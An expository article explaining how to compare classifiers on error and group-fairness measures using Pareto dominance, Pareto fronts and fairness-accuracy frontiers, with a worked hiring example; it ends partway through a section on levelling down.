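# Pareto dominance, Pareto fronts and hypervolume for comparing accuracy and fairness in machine learning

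## How accuracy and group fairness are measured

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to pick out borrowers who are likely to repay, and employers use them to screen applications. A classifier can be accurate overall and still treat groups of people unequally, and reducing the inequality often lowers accuracy. Researchers therefore compare models on both accuracy and fairness, using three tools from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with more than one goal. The tools are Pareto dominance (one model is at least as good as another on both counts and better on one), the Pareto front (the models that no other model dominates) and the hypervolume (a single number that summarises a whole front). All three start from two numbers per model, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and the fairness number can measure several different things.

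### From decisions to rates

In an invented example, a company screens 1,000 job applicants with a binary classifier, a model with only two possible outputs, positive (invite to an interview) and negative (turn away). The applicants belong to two groups of 500. Group 2 is the protected group, whose members are at risk of worse treatment because of a trait such as sex, race or age. In truth, 300 of the applicants (30%) are suitable for the job, 200 in group 1 and 100 in group 2. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are truly positive, which here means suitable for the job, so the base rate is 0.40 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 2.

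A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of truth and decision. For one model, which will go by the name A, the counts and the rates that follow from them are these:

| Model A | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (suitable, invited) | 155 | 70 |
| False negatives (suitable, turned away) | 45 | 30 |
| False positives (unsuitable, invited) | 45 | 20 |
| True negatives (unsuitable, turned away) | 255 | 380 |
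| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| True positive rate | 0.775 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a positive decision. In group 1, it is (155 + 45) / 500 = 0.40. The true positive rate is the same share among suitable people, 155 / 200 = 0.775, and the false positive rate is the share among unsuitable people, 45 / 300 = 0.15.

Error is the share of all people whom the model classifies wrongly:

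error = (false positives + false negatives) / number of people

Model A's error is (45 + 20 + 45 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.14. Accuracy is 1 minus error, so model A's accuracy is 0.86. Error is more convenient than accuracy because smaller values are better for both error and disparity.

### Three measures of disparity

Disparity is the size of the difference in a chosen rate between groups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the three gaps below as standard in fairness evaluations of binary classifiers.

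**Demographic parity difference.** This is the gap in selection rates:

|selection rate in group 1 − selection rate in group 2| = |0.40 − 0.18| = 0.22

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the gap is zero. Its formula does not use the true outcomes, so it is useful when they are unknown. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relies on an equivalent test in its framework for cases where an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. Ignoring the true outcomes is also the measure's main weakness, because a company could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other and still have a gap of zero, as long as it selected the same percentage of each.

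**Equal opportunity difference.** This is the gap in true positive rates:

|true positive rate in group 1 − true positive rate in group 2| = |0.775 − 0.70| = 0.075

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the idea that people who deserve the good outcome should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. The measure covers only those people, so it doesn't change if a model gives the good outcome to far more undeserving people from one group than from the other.

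**Equalized odds difference.** This is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and in false positive rate:

max(|0.775 − 0.70|, |0.15 − 0.05|) = max(0.075, 0.10) = 0.10

Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds as the condition that the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate are both zero. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, uses the larger of the two gaps to measure how far a model is from that condition.

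Model A's disparity is thus 0.22, 0.075 or 0.10, depending on the measure. Calling one model "fairer" than another means little without specifying the rate.

With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest. An example in Fairlearn's guide has 18 people in three groups with selection rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, so the demographic parity difference is 0.25. The equalized odds difference for the same predictions is 1.0, the worst possible value, but it depends on only three people. One group has two people whose true label is negative, and both received a positive decision, while another group has one such person, who received a negative decision.

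Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, also list rates calculated among people who received the same decision, such as the share of selected people who are truly positive. Some researchers divide one group's rate by the other's instead of subtracting. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, define all eight of their metrics as ratios and tie them to the "80% rule" of US employment law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Model A's ratio of selection rates is 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45. The Fairlearn project cautions against applying the 80% threshold in other settings, since even in US employment cases it is only a first indication of discrimination.

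### Why lower disparity can cost accuracy

A difference in base rates is one reason why reducing the demographic parity difference can increase error. A perfect classifier would invite exactly the suitable applicants, 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Its error would be 0 and its demographic parity difference 0.20. As Hardt and colleagues observed, demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership.

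Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the unavoidable error is. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2|

A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes in that group, and the group's error rate must be at least as large as the difference. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate. If their base rates are 0.40 and 0.20, the distances from the shared selection rate to the two base rates add up to at least 0.20, and so do the two error rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 0.10 or more.

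Even a company that knew exactly which applicants were suitable would face this limit. To invite 30% of each group, it would have to turn away 50 suitable people in group 1 and invite 50 unsuitable people in group 2, for an overall error of 0.10. That figure depends on the groups being equal in size. Zhao and Gordon note that when the protected group is a small minority, overall error can stay low even though the error within that group is large.

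If some disparity remains, then by the same argument the two errors must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity difference. At a disparity of 0.20 or more, this bound no longer requires any error.

Base rates also connect the three measures of disparity to one another. In each group,

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

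Subtracting one group's equation from the other's splits the demographic parity difference into three parts, as Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, show. The first comes from the gap in true positive rates, the second from the gap in false positive rates, and the third is the base-rate gap multiplied by the distance between group 2's true and false positive rates. For model A:

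0.40 × 0.075 + 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 0.22

More than half of model A's disparity therefore comes from the third part. If the company lowered group 1's rates to those of group 2, both gaps in group 1's favour would close, but a demographic parity difference of 0.13 would remain.

For the third part to vanish as well, the base rates must be equal or the true positive rate must equal the false positive rate. In the second case, the model selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a hypothetical bank whose two groups of mortgage applicants have base rates of 0.33 and 0.10. When the bank selects 30% of each group and finds 70% of the good borrowers in each, the false positive rate is 0.10 in one group and about 0.26 in the other. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The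 Pokémon Theorem*, prove the general version for risk scores. If base rates differ, a score that has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, has no predictive signal.

Equalized odds on its own does not exclude the perfect classifier, which has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. It can still reduce accuracy if the features predict the outcome less well for one group. For example, an employment history may be less informative about people who have had fewer chances to build one. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, which no model can remove with the same features, and two parts that depend on the model and the training sample. If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible classifier has unequal errors. Model A's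 errors are 0.18 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2. If no model could do better with the same features, the only way to equalise the errors would be to make more mistakes in group 2.

Chen and colleagues conclude from this that it is better to collect better data before constraining the model. New features that distinguish suitable from unsuitable people in the worse-predicted group can reduce both error and disparity. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) attributes the trade-off in equal opportunity to biased data. It argues that unequal opportunities in the past make the positives and negatives of the disadvantaged group "less separable", and that the trade-off would disappear on ideal, unbiased data. These findings are more useful to a researcher planning a new data collection than to a company that must decide with the records it has.

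The accuracy lost by making a model fairer depends on the dataset. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) compare two imaginary communities, one where crime rates are the same in every racial group and one where historical factors have made them unequal. They note that a model that treats the groups alike loses more accuracy in the second community, and conclude that a single limit for every dataset, such as a disparity below 10%, is impractical.

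Disparity can also be reduced without losing accuracy. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, give a toy example with six people, two in one group and four in the other. At first the model gives a positive decision to nobody in the small group and to three people in the large one. After the researchers change the weights of the training examples, only one person in the large group gets a positive decision. The demographic parity difference falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and accuracy stays at four out of six because the model corrects one mistake and makes a new one. However, nobody in the small group is better off, and a deserving person in the large group loses a positive decision. On real data, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a data augmentation technique improved both accuracy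 and fairness on several image datasets, while methods that add a fairness penalty to training showed pronounced trade-offs. The amount of accuracy lost when disparity is reduced has to be measured, because it varies with the dataset, the fairness measure and the method.

### Five models on one plot

Suppose that the company has five models to choose from. Each is a pair (error, disparity), where disparity means the demographic parity difference.

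| Model | Origin | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | method M | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| B | method N | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| C | method M | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| D | a further candidate | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| K | constant predictor | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Methods M and N are two ways of training a classifier. M yields A under one setting and C under another that puts more weight on fairness. K is a constant predictor, a model that gives everyone the same decision. It rejects all 1,000 applicants, including the 300 suitable ones, so its error is 0.30. Both selection rates are 0, so its disparity is also 0. K has no disparity in true or false positive rates either. Zero disparity is therefore easy to reach if error does not matter, and Hardt and colleagues mention constant predictors as a trivial way to satisfy equalized odds.

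On a plot with error on the horizontal axis and disparity on the vertical axis, the ideal model would be at (0, 0), the bottom left corner. A is the leftmost of the five points and by far the highest. B is a little to the right of A and much lower. D is slightly to the right of B and slightly higher. C is far to the right, just above the horizontal axis, and K is further right, on the axis. Without D, the points descend from left to right, steeply from A to B and gently from B through C to K.

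B is clearly better than D because it has both less error and less disparity, but choosing between A and B is harder. If the company switched from A to B, it would misclassify 30 more applicants per 1,000 and cut the gap in selection rates from 22 percentage points to 8. Those two figures alone are not enough to decide whether the exchange is a good one. The methods are even harder to rank, because M produces two quite different models and N produces one that lies between them. How can we judge whether one model or method is better than another when one has less error and the other has less disparity?

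## When one model dominates another

Pareto dominance is the general rule behind the judgement that B is better than D. Let a and b be two models and let aᵢ be the value of model a on objective i, where smaller values are better on every objective. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, distinguish three versions of the relation:

| Relation | Condition | Example |
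|---|---|---|
| a weakly dominates b | aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i | Every model weakly dominates itself |
| a dominates b | aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and aⱼ < bⱼ for at least one j | B dominates a model with error 0.17 and disparity 0.10 |
| a strongly dominates b | aᵢ < bᵢ for every i | B strongly dominates D |

"Dominates" on its own means the middle version, which some authors call strict dominance. Two models are incomparable if they differ on at least one objective and neither dominates the other.

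The company's five models form ten pairs, and in only one pair does one model dominate the other. B dominates D because 0.17 < 0.19 and 0.08 < 0.10. A, B and C are mutually incomparable, since each step from A to B to C lowers disparity and raises error. The constant predictor K is incomparable with all the others. No model could strongly dominate K, because K's disparity is 0 and disparity cannot be negative. To dominate K in the ordinary sense, a model would need a disparity of 0 and an error below 0.30.

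Incomparable models are not necessarily equally good. A is incomparable with both B and D, yet B is better than D. If incomparable models were always equally good, B and D would both be as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. Dominance is transitive, so if B dominates D and D dominates a third model, B also dominates that model.

### Weights and units

The company can tell whether one model dominates another without deciding how much error a given amount of disparity is worth. Suppose it scores each model by a weighted sum, w × error + v × disparity, where a lower score is better. B dominates D, so B scores better for all positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. A has 0.03 less error but 0.14 more disparity, so A scores better only if w is more than about 4.7 times v (0.14 / 0.03). For any two incomparable models, some weights favour one and some favour the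 other. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) makes the same point about software design, where different decision makers may prefer different trade-offs on the same problem.

*Characterization of Pareto Dominance* (Voorneveld, 2002) proves that Pareto dominance is the only nontrivial partial order on lists of real numbers that has several intuitive properties. A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

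Changing the units of an objective also leaves dominance unchanged. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* that the set of undominated solutions stays the same when any strictly increasing function is applied to an objective. If f is strictly increasing, then x ≤ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y), and x < y exactly when f(x) < f(y), so every comparison in the definition of dominance has the same result after the change. The company could report error as a percentage and square the disparity, and B would still dominate D.

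Unlike dominance, a weighted sum can change which model is better when the units change. With equal weights and both error and disparity expressed as shares, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.25, so B is better. If the company enters error as a percentage and leaves disparity as a share, A scores 14.22 and B scores 17.08, so A is better.

Auger and colleagues remark that the word "strictly" matters. Rounding never reverses an order, but it can turn a difference into a tie. Rounded to one decimal place, B and D both have error 0.2 and disparity 0.1, so neither dominates the other.

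*On Upper Approximations of Pareto Fronts* (2017) points out that invariance can also considerably reduce the computation in radiotherapy planning, because a simpler objective that ranks the plans in the same order can replace a complicated one.

Unlike a change of units, replacing a difference between groups with a ratio can change which model dominates. Suppose that one model selects 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, while another selects 10% and 5%. The second model has the smaller difference (0.05 versus 0.10), but the first has the ratio closer to 1 (0.75 versus 0.50). If the two models had the same error, the second would dominate on differences and the first would dominate on ratios.

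### How often dominance decides

In many comparisons, neither model dominates. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate how often dominance would separate two solutions picked at random. They assume that the objectives are independent and that ties do not occur. Each solution then has a 1/2 chance of being the better one on any given objective, and a (1/2)ᵐ chance of being better on all m objectives. Either of the two could be the winner, so the probability that one dominates the other is

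2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2^(1−m)

This is 0.5 for two objectives, 0.25 for three, 0.0625 for five and about 0.002 for ten.

Real objectives are seldom independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that one solution is more likely to dominate another if the objectives are positively correlated, and less likely if they are negatively correlated. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) explains that a negative correlation means the objectives conflict, while a strong positive correlation leaves only a few undominated solutions. When reducing disparity lowers accuracy, the two objectives conflict, and one model will dominate the other in fewer than half of the pairs.

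Allmendinger and colleagues also counted undominated solutions in artificial test problems called NK-landscapes. They generated 30 problems for each number of objectives. Each problem had ten yes-or-no variables and therefore 1,024 possible solutions. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. The percentages would differ for classifiers, but the share of undominated solutions generally rises as objectives are added.

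Adding an objective cannot make two incomparable models comparable, because a model that dominates another on the longer list of objectives is at least as good on every objective in the shorter list. A new objective can create dominance only between models that tie on all the earlier ones. It can, however, remove dominance. Suppose that the company also measures the equalized odds difference and finds 0.125 for B and 0.02 for D. B is still better on error and demographic parity difference, but it no longer dominates D. A researcher who treats every available fairness metric as a separate objective will therefore find few dominated models, even if some of the models are poor.

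### Should anyone choose a dominated model?

Under the Edgeworth–Pareto principle, nobody should choose a dominated model. According to Baskov and Noghin (2021), in *The Edgeworth–Pareto Principle in the Case of a Type-2 Fuzzy Preference Relation*, researchers relied on this principle without a proper justification until the start of the 21st century. Baskov and Noghin trace it to two axioms. The first, the Pareto axiom, is that the decision maker prefers better values on the criteria. The second is that an option that loses a direct comparison with another should not be chosen as the best of the whole set. If a decision maker rejects either axiom, the best choice may be a dominated one.

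For models compared on error and disparity, the argument runs as follows:

1. Error and disparity cover everything that matters in the choice.
2. Less disparity is better at equal error, and less error is better at equal disparity.
3. The measured values of error and disparity are the true ones.
4. Therefore, if one model dominates another, it is the better of the two, and the company should not choose the other.

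Error and disparity usually don't cover everything that matters. D might be cheaper to run than B or easier to explain to rejected applicants. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) lists model size, prediction time and interpretability among the objectives that researchers add to predictive performance. The company can measure whatever is missing and add it as an objective. If D is cheaper, then neither model dominates the other once cost is included, and the company can weigh the saving against the extra error and disparity. However, dominance settles fewer comparisons as objectives are added.

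Smola and Smola show that a list of fairness criteria can never be complete. Each criterion in their main theorem holds if the average of some function of people's features is equal in two groups. Whenever the data of the two groups differ, any finite list of criteria that hold leaves out another that fails, even if the base rates are equal. However, the largest possible remaining violation shrinks as well-chosen criteria are added to the list. The theorem covers every kind of difference between the groups, including those that nobody would consider unfair. A company needs to include only the differences that matter for its decision, and there may be few of them.

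A dominance argument can depend on which objectives are chosen. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use dominance to criticise causal definitions of fairness, which concern what would have happened if the decision, or a person's race, had been different. They simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and compared admission policies by the number of graduates and the number of students admitted from a target racial group. For each definition, the policy that satisfied it and best served both goals was worse on both than some other policy. They proved that the same happens for almost every distribution of applicants under most of the definitions, and gave an analogous result for ordinary equalized odds. Under two of the definitions, the simulated college had to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their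 qualifications.

This is a strong result for anyone who values only graduates and diversity. Someone who believes that race should not affect admission, even indirectly, has complying with that principle as a third objective. For them, a policy that violates the principle cannot dominate one that complies with it. Nilforoshan and colleagues respond that the constrained policies may harm the groups that the definitions are supposed to protect. This response works well against someone who values a definition because it protects those groups, but less well against someone who values equal treatment for its own sake.

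**Is less disparity better at equal error?** A company can close a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other, as in the six-person example of Saini and colleagues. Requiring equal overall error limits such changes, because extra mistakes in one place must be offset by fewer elsewhere. This protection is only partial, because overall error treats rejecting a suitable person and selecting an unsuitable one as equally bad.

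Another reply is to keep disparity out of the dominance test. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) first compares policies by the welfare of each group and discards those that another policy dominates, then chooses among the rest by fairness. Under this rule, a smaller disparity can never justify a policy that leaves one group worse off and the other no better off.

The measured values are estimates from a limited sample, and Feurer and colleagues show that a model can be undominated on validation data but dominated on test data. A claim of dominance is safer when the dominating model leads by more than the likely noise. B leads D by 0.02 on each objective, which for error means 20 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants.

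Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the axiom that excludes dominated options. Baskov and Noghin mention methods that instead accept a "satisfactory" solution, which may be dominated. If further search was expensive, a company could sensibly stop once it had found D. But once it also has B, the cost of searching is no longer a reason to use D.

### How the fairness metric changes the result

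The choice of fairness metric affects whether the objectives include everything that matters. A perfect predictor, which invites exactly the suitable applicants, has an error of 0 and an equalized odds difference of 0. No model can do better on either, so it dominates every imperfect model on these two objectives.

If the company measures disparity by the demographic parity difference, which is 0.20 for the perfect predictor, the perfect predictor still dominates A. But it is incomparable with K, whose disparity is 0, and with every other model whose disparity is below 0.20, because Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that all such models make mistakes.

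The metric can also change the comparison between more realistic models. Suppose that B and D have the following rates, which are consistent with their error and demographic parity difference:

| Model | True positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | Error | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775, 0.70 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
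| B | 0.685, 0.81 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| K | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

B has a small gap in selection rates partly because it selects 81% of the suitable applicants in group 2 but only 68.5% of those in group 1. The equalized odds difference counts this as a disparity. A and B were incomparable on error and demographic parity, but A strongly dominates B on error and equalized odds difference. B dominated D under demographic parity, but the two are now incomparable.

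The company cannot use dominance to choose between the metrics. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its decisions match the actual outcomes. On that view, a metric that rates the perfect predictor as unequal measures the wrong thing. The argument is less convincing if the outcomes reflect past unequal opportunities, because a model that predicts them perfectly will pass the inequality on. The company could avoid the choice by keeping both metrics as separate objectives, but it would then learn very little from dominance. A, B, D and K would all be incomparable with one another, and the only dominance left in the table would be the perfect predictor's over A.

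## Dominance over group errors and dominance over the gap between them

Overall error does not show which group the mistakes fall on. Switching to a model that dominates on overall error and on the difference in error between groups can still leave one group worse off. Some researchers therefore treat each group's error as a separate objective. Others count a model as better only if it lowers the group errors without widening the difference between them. These approaches can rank the same two models differently.

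### Three orderings

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates in group 1 and group 2, and let the gap be the size of the difference, |e₁ − e₂|. Each ordering applies the usual definition of dominance to its own list of objectives:

| Ordering | Objectives, all to be minimised |
|---|---|
| Error and gap | Overall error; the gap |
| Group errors | e₁; e₂ |
| Fairness-accuracy | e₁; e₂; the gap |

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) compares models on group errors. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fairness-accuracy ordering. Both allow other measures of loss in place of the error rate.

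Suppose the two groups are equal in size, so that overall error is the average of e₁ and e₂. A model with group errors (0.13, 0.15) has an overall error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.02. A model with group errors (0.05, 0.25) has an overall error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.20. The first model dominates the second on overall error and gap. On group errors the two models are incomparable, because the first has a higher error on group 1 (0.13 versus 0.05) and a lower error on group 2 (0.15 versus 0.25).

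A model can also dominate another on group errors without dominating it on error and gap. A model with group errors (0.10, 0.20) is better for both groups than one with (0.20, 0.22), but its gap is 0.10 rather than 0.02, so the two are incomparable on error and gap.

| Comparison | Error and gap | Group errors | Fairness-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.15) and (0.05, 0.25) | The first dominates | Incomparable | Incomparable |
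| (0.10, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.22) | Incomparable | The first dominates | Incomparable |

The fairness-accuracy ordering is the most demanding. Under it, one model dominates another exactly when it dominates both on group errors and on the pair of error and gap.

Only the error-and-gap ordering depends on group sizes. The model with errors (0.13, 0.15) has the lower overall error only if group 1 makes up less than about 56% of the people. If group 1 is larger than that, neither model dominates.

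The group errors of four of the company's models follow from their true and false positive rates:

| Model | e₁ | e₂ | Overall error | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.14 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.198 | 0.142 | 0.17 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
| K | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.200 |

On group errors, A dominates B, B dominates D, and D dominates K, so the four models are completely ranked. On overall error and gap, none of A, B and D dominates another, because each step from A to B to D narrows the gap but raises overall error. All three dominate the constant predictor K. K rejects everyone, so its selection rates are equal across groups, but its error gap is the largest because rejection is a mistake for 40% of group 1 and only 20% of group 2.

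Applicants in group 2 may be better off with B than with A, even though B's error in that group is higher. B invites 133 of them, compared with 90 under A, and 81 of those invited are suitable, compared with 70. Its error is higher because it also invites 52 unsuitable people instead of 20, and those people may not mind being invited. Group error is a better guide to people's interests in medicine, where the patient and the hospital both want a correct diagnosis. Martinez and colleagues recommend their approach for fields such as healthcare, where the quality of the service matters most.

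### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez and colleagues say that a classifier does "no unnecessary harm" if no other available classifier dominates it on group errors. Raising one group's error is then acceptable only if another group benefits. Many classifiers can meet this condition, so Martinez and colleagues choose the one with the smallest error for its worst-off group and call it minimax Pareto fair.

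Suppose the undominated models have group errors (0.06, 0.26), (0.08, 0.22) and (0.10, 0.20). Their largest errors are 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20, so the minimax choice is (0.10, 0.20), which also has the smallest gap. Martinez and colleagues state that for two groups, minimising the worst error and minimising the gap always select the same Pareto-optimal classifier. This holds if the undominated models form an unbroken curve, but it can fail for a short list of models. For example, if the only models are (0.20, 0.19) and (0.10, 0.195), neither dominates the other, and the minimax rule selects the second although the first has the smaller gap.

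With three or more groups, the two rules can select different models even on an unbroken curve. Suppose two models have group errors of (0.10, 0.25, 0.30) and (0.15, 0.20, 0.32). The second has a smaller difference between its highest and lowest errors, 0.17 instead of 0.20, but both of those errors are higher than in the first. The second is still undominated because its error for the middle group is lower. The minimax rule selects the first because its highest error is lower.

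The minimax choice may leave a gap between the groups' errors, as (0.10, 0.20) does. Martinez and colleagues prove that a classifier with equal errors can never be better for any group than the minimax choice. If a classifier had an error of 0.18 in both groups, for example, (0.10, 0.20) would not have been the minimax choice, because its worst error is higher. Equal errors must therefore be at least 0.20. A policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and add mistakes in group 1 until that group's error also reaches 0.20, but this doesn't help group 2. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to the policymaker and supply the model without the added mistakes.

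### When worse results for both groups can be on the frontier

A model with higher error than another for both groups is always dominated when models are compared on group errors. It may not be dominated under the fairness-accuracy ordering, because the gap between its group errors may be smaller. Liang and colleagues proved that whether this can happen depends on what information about each person the algorithm uses.

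The argument starts from the feasible set, which contains every pair of group errors that some algorithm can reach with the given inputs. An algorithm may make random choices. If it applies one rule to a random half of people and another rule to the rest, its group errors lie halfway between those of the two rules. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates under the fairness-accuracy ordering.

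Three points determine the shape of this frontier: the pair with the lowest error for group 1, the pair with the lowest error for group 2, and the pair with the smallest gap. Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both groups' best points, with a tie allowed at one of them. Otherwise they are group-balanced, which usually means each group has the lower error at its own best point.

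**Group-balanced inputs.** Suppose group 2 scores lower than group 1 on an admission test at the same ability, perhaps because its members have less access to coaching. A cutoff of 60 is best for group 1 and gives group errors (0.10, 0.18). A cutoff of 50 is best for group 2 and gives (0.18, 0.10), and a cutoff of 55 makes the errors equal, at (0.12, 0.12). Moving the cutoff between 50 and 60 lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

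Here the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto front for group errors. Reducing the gap never requires higher errors for both groups, because trading one group's error against the other's can close the gap completely. For example, a cutoff of 55 has no gap and gives lower errors for both groups than a proposal with errors (0.15, 0.17), which has a gap of 0.02.

Liang and colleagues give an example of group-skewed inputs in which half of each group is truly positive and the only input is a test result. The test is always right for group 1 and right 60% of the time for group 2. An algorithm that follows the test has an error of 0 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2, or (0, 0.40), which is the lowest possible error for each group. An algorithm that ignores the test has errors (0.50, 0.50), and one that follows it for a random half of people has errors (0.25, 0.45).

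The gap falls from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0 along this line while both errors rise. Every point on the line belongs to the fairness-accuracy frontier. Using the test more often lowers group 1's error five times as fast as group 2's, so any gain in accuracy widens the gap. In general, if inputs are skewed, the frontier contains the Pareto front for group errors and an extra stretch from the disadvantaged group's best point to the fairest point, along which both errors rise and the gap shrinks.

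The general proof uses the fact that lowering both errors by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, so a pair that can be improved this way cannot be on the frontier. With balanced inputs, every feasible pair off the Pareto front either can be improved this way or is worse on all three objectives than one of the groups' best points. With skewed inputs, neither is true of the pairs on the extra stretch of the frontier.

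How much must a decision maker care about equality to choose a point on that stretch? Liang and colleagues show that weighted sums are enough to trace out the whole frontier. Suppose that a hospital minimises

e₁ + e₂ + w × gap

The score is 0.40 + 0.40w if the hospital follows the test and 1.00 if it ignores the test. The hospital should ignore the test if w is more than 1.5, that is, if the gap counts more than one and a half times as much as each group's error. With balanced inputs, no value of w would make the hospital choose a model that is worse for both groups than another available model.

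The journal version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means only that someone with a consistent preference for lower errors and a smaller gap could make that choice. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether such a preference is good. The preferences they consider range from minimising average error to minimising the gap first and using error only to break ties.

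Skewed inputs are likely when the data describe one group better than the other. Liang and colleagues mention medical records that are more accurate for high-income patients, and SAT scores that predict college grades better for high-income students. They also examined two healthcare datasets. One was group-skewed, and the other counted as balanced because both groups' best points had equal errors. Two datasets are too few to show which case is more common. Liu and Molinari (2024) developed a way to estimate the frontier from a finite sample in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*.

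The basic theorem uses the same loss for accuracy and fairness, so it does not directly cover a company that measures accuracy by error and fairness by selection rates. Liang and colleagues extend the result to that case with a more general version of group balance. The theorem also holds if the gap is a ratio of errors instead of a difference, but the frontier is then larger.

### What changes when group identity is an input

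If the algorithm knows which group each person belongs to, it can use the best rule for each group. Both groups then reach their lowest possible error, so the Pareto front for group errors is a single point. Martinez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for features that predict group membership almost perfectly.

For the admission test, the school could apply a cutoff of 60 to group 1 and 50 to group 2. Each group's error would then be 0.10, which is lower for both groups than under a shared cutoff of 55. Liang and colleagues prove that when inputs are strictly balanced, adding group identity makes it possible to reduce both groups' errors from any point on the frontier without it.

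In the medical example, using group identity as an input leaves the best point at (0, 0.40) but allows equality at lower error rates. The hospital can follow the test for everyone in group 2 and deliberately make mistakes in group 1 until the errors are (0.40, 0.40), instead of ignoring the test and ending at (0.50, 0.50). In the weighted sum, equal errors now win if w is more than 1, down from 1.5. The frontier is a flat line on which group 1's error rises from 0 to 0.40 while group 2's stays at 0.40. Whenever group identity is an input and the groups' lowest errors differ, the only way to narrow the gap once each group's error is at its lowest is to harm the better-off group without helping the other.

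This also affects what a regulator should do if it controls the inputs but a hospital that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Without group identity, a regulator that wanted only equal errors would ban the test, since the hospital would otherwise use it and produce a gap. With group identity, the regulator could let the hospital see accurate results for group 2 and blurred results for group 1, which leads to (0.40, 0.40). Liang and colleagues report a real case of such blurring: in 1997, administrators at UC Berkeley grouped applicants' law school test scores into intervals before passing them to the law school's admissions committee.

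More generally, when group identity is available, every such regulator would be making a mistake by completely banning another input that would change the best decision for some people in the disadvantaged group. This assumes that the regulator may blur information differently for each group. Two patients who differ only in their group could then receive different decisions, and Liang and colleagues leave open how the law on unequal treatment should apply to that.

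### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, or by making every group worse off, without benefiting the worst-off. The six-person example of Saini and colleagues shows how easily the usual metrics reward it:

| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions in the small group | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Positive decisions in the large group | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
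| Error in the small group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error in the large group | 0.25 | 0.25 |
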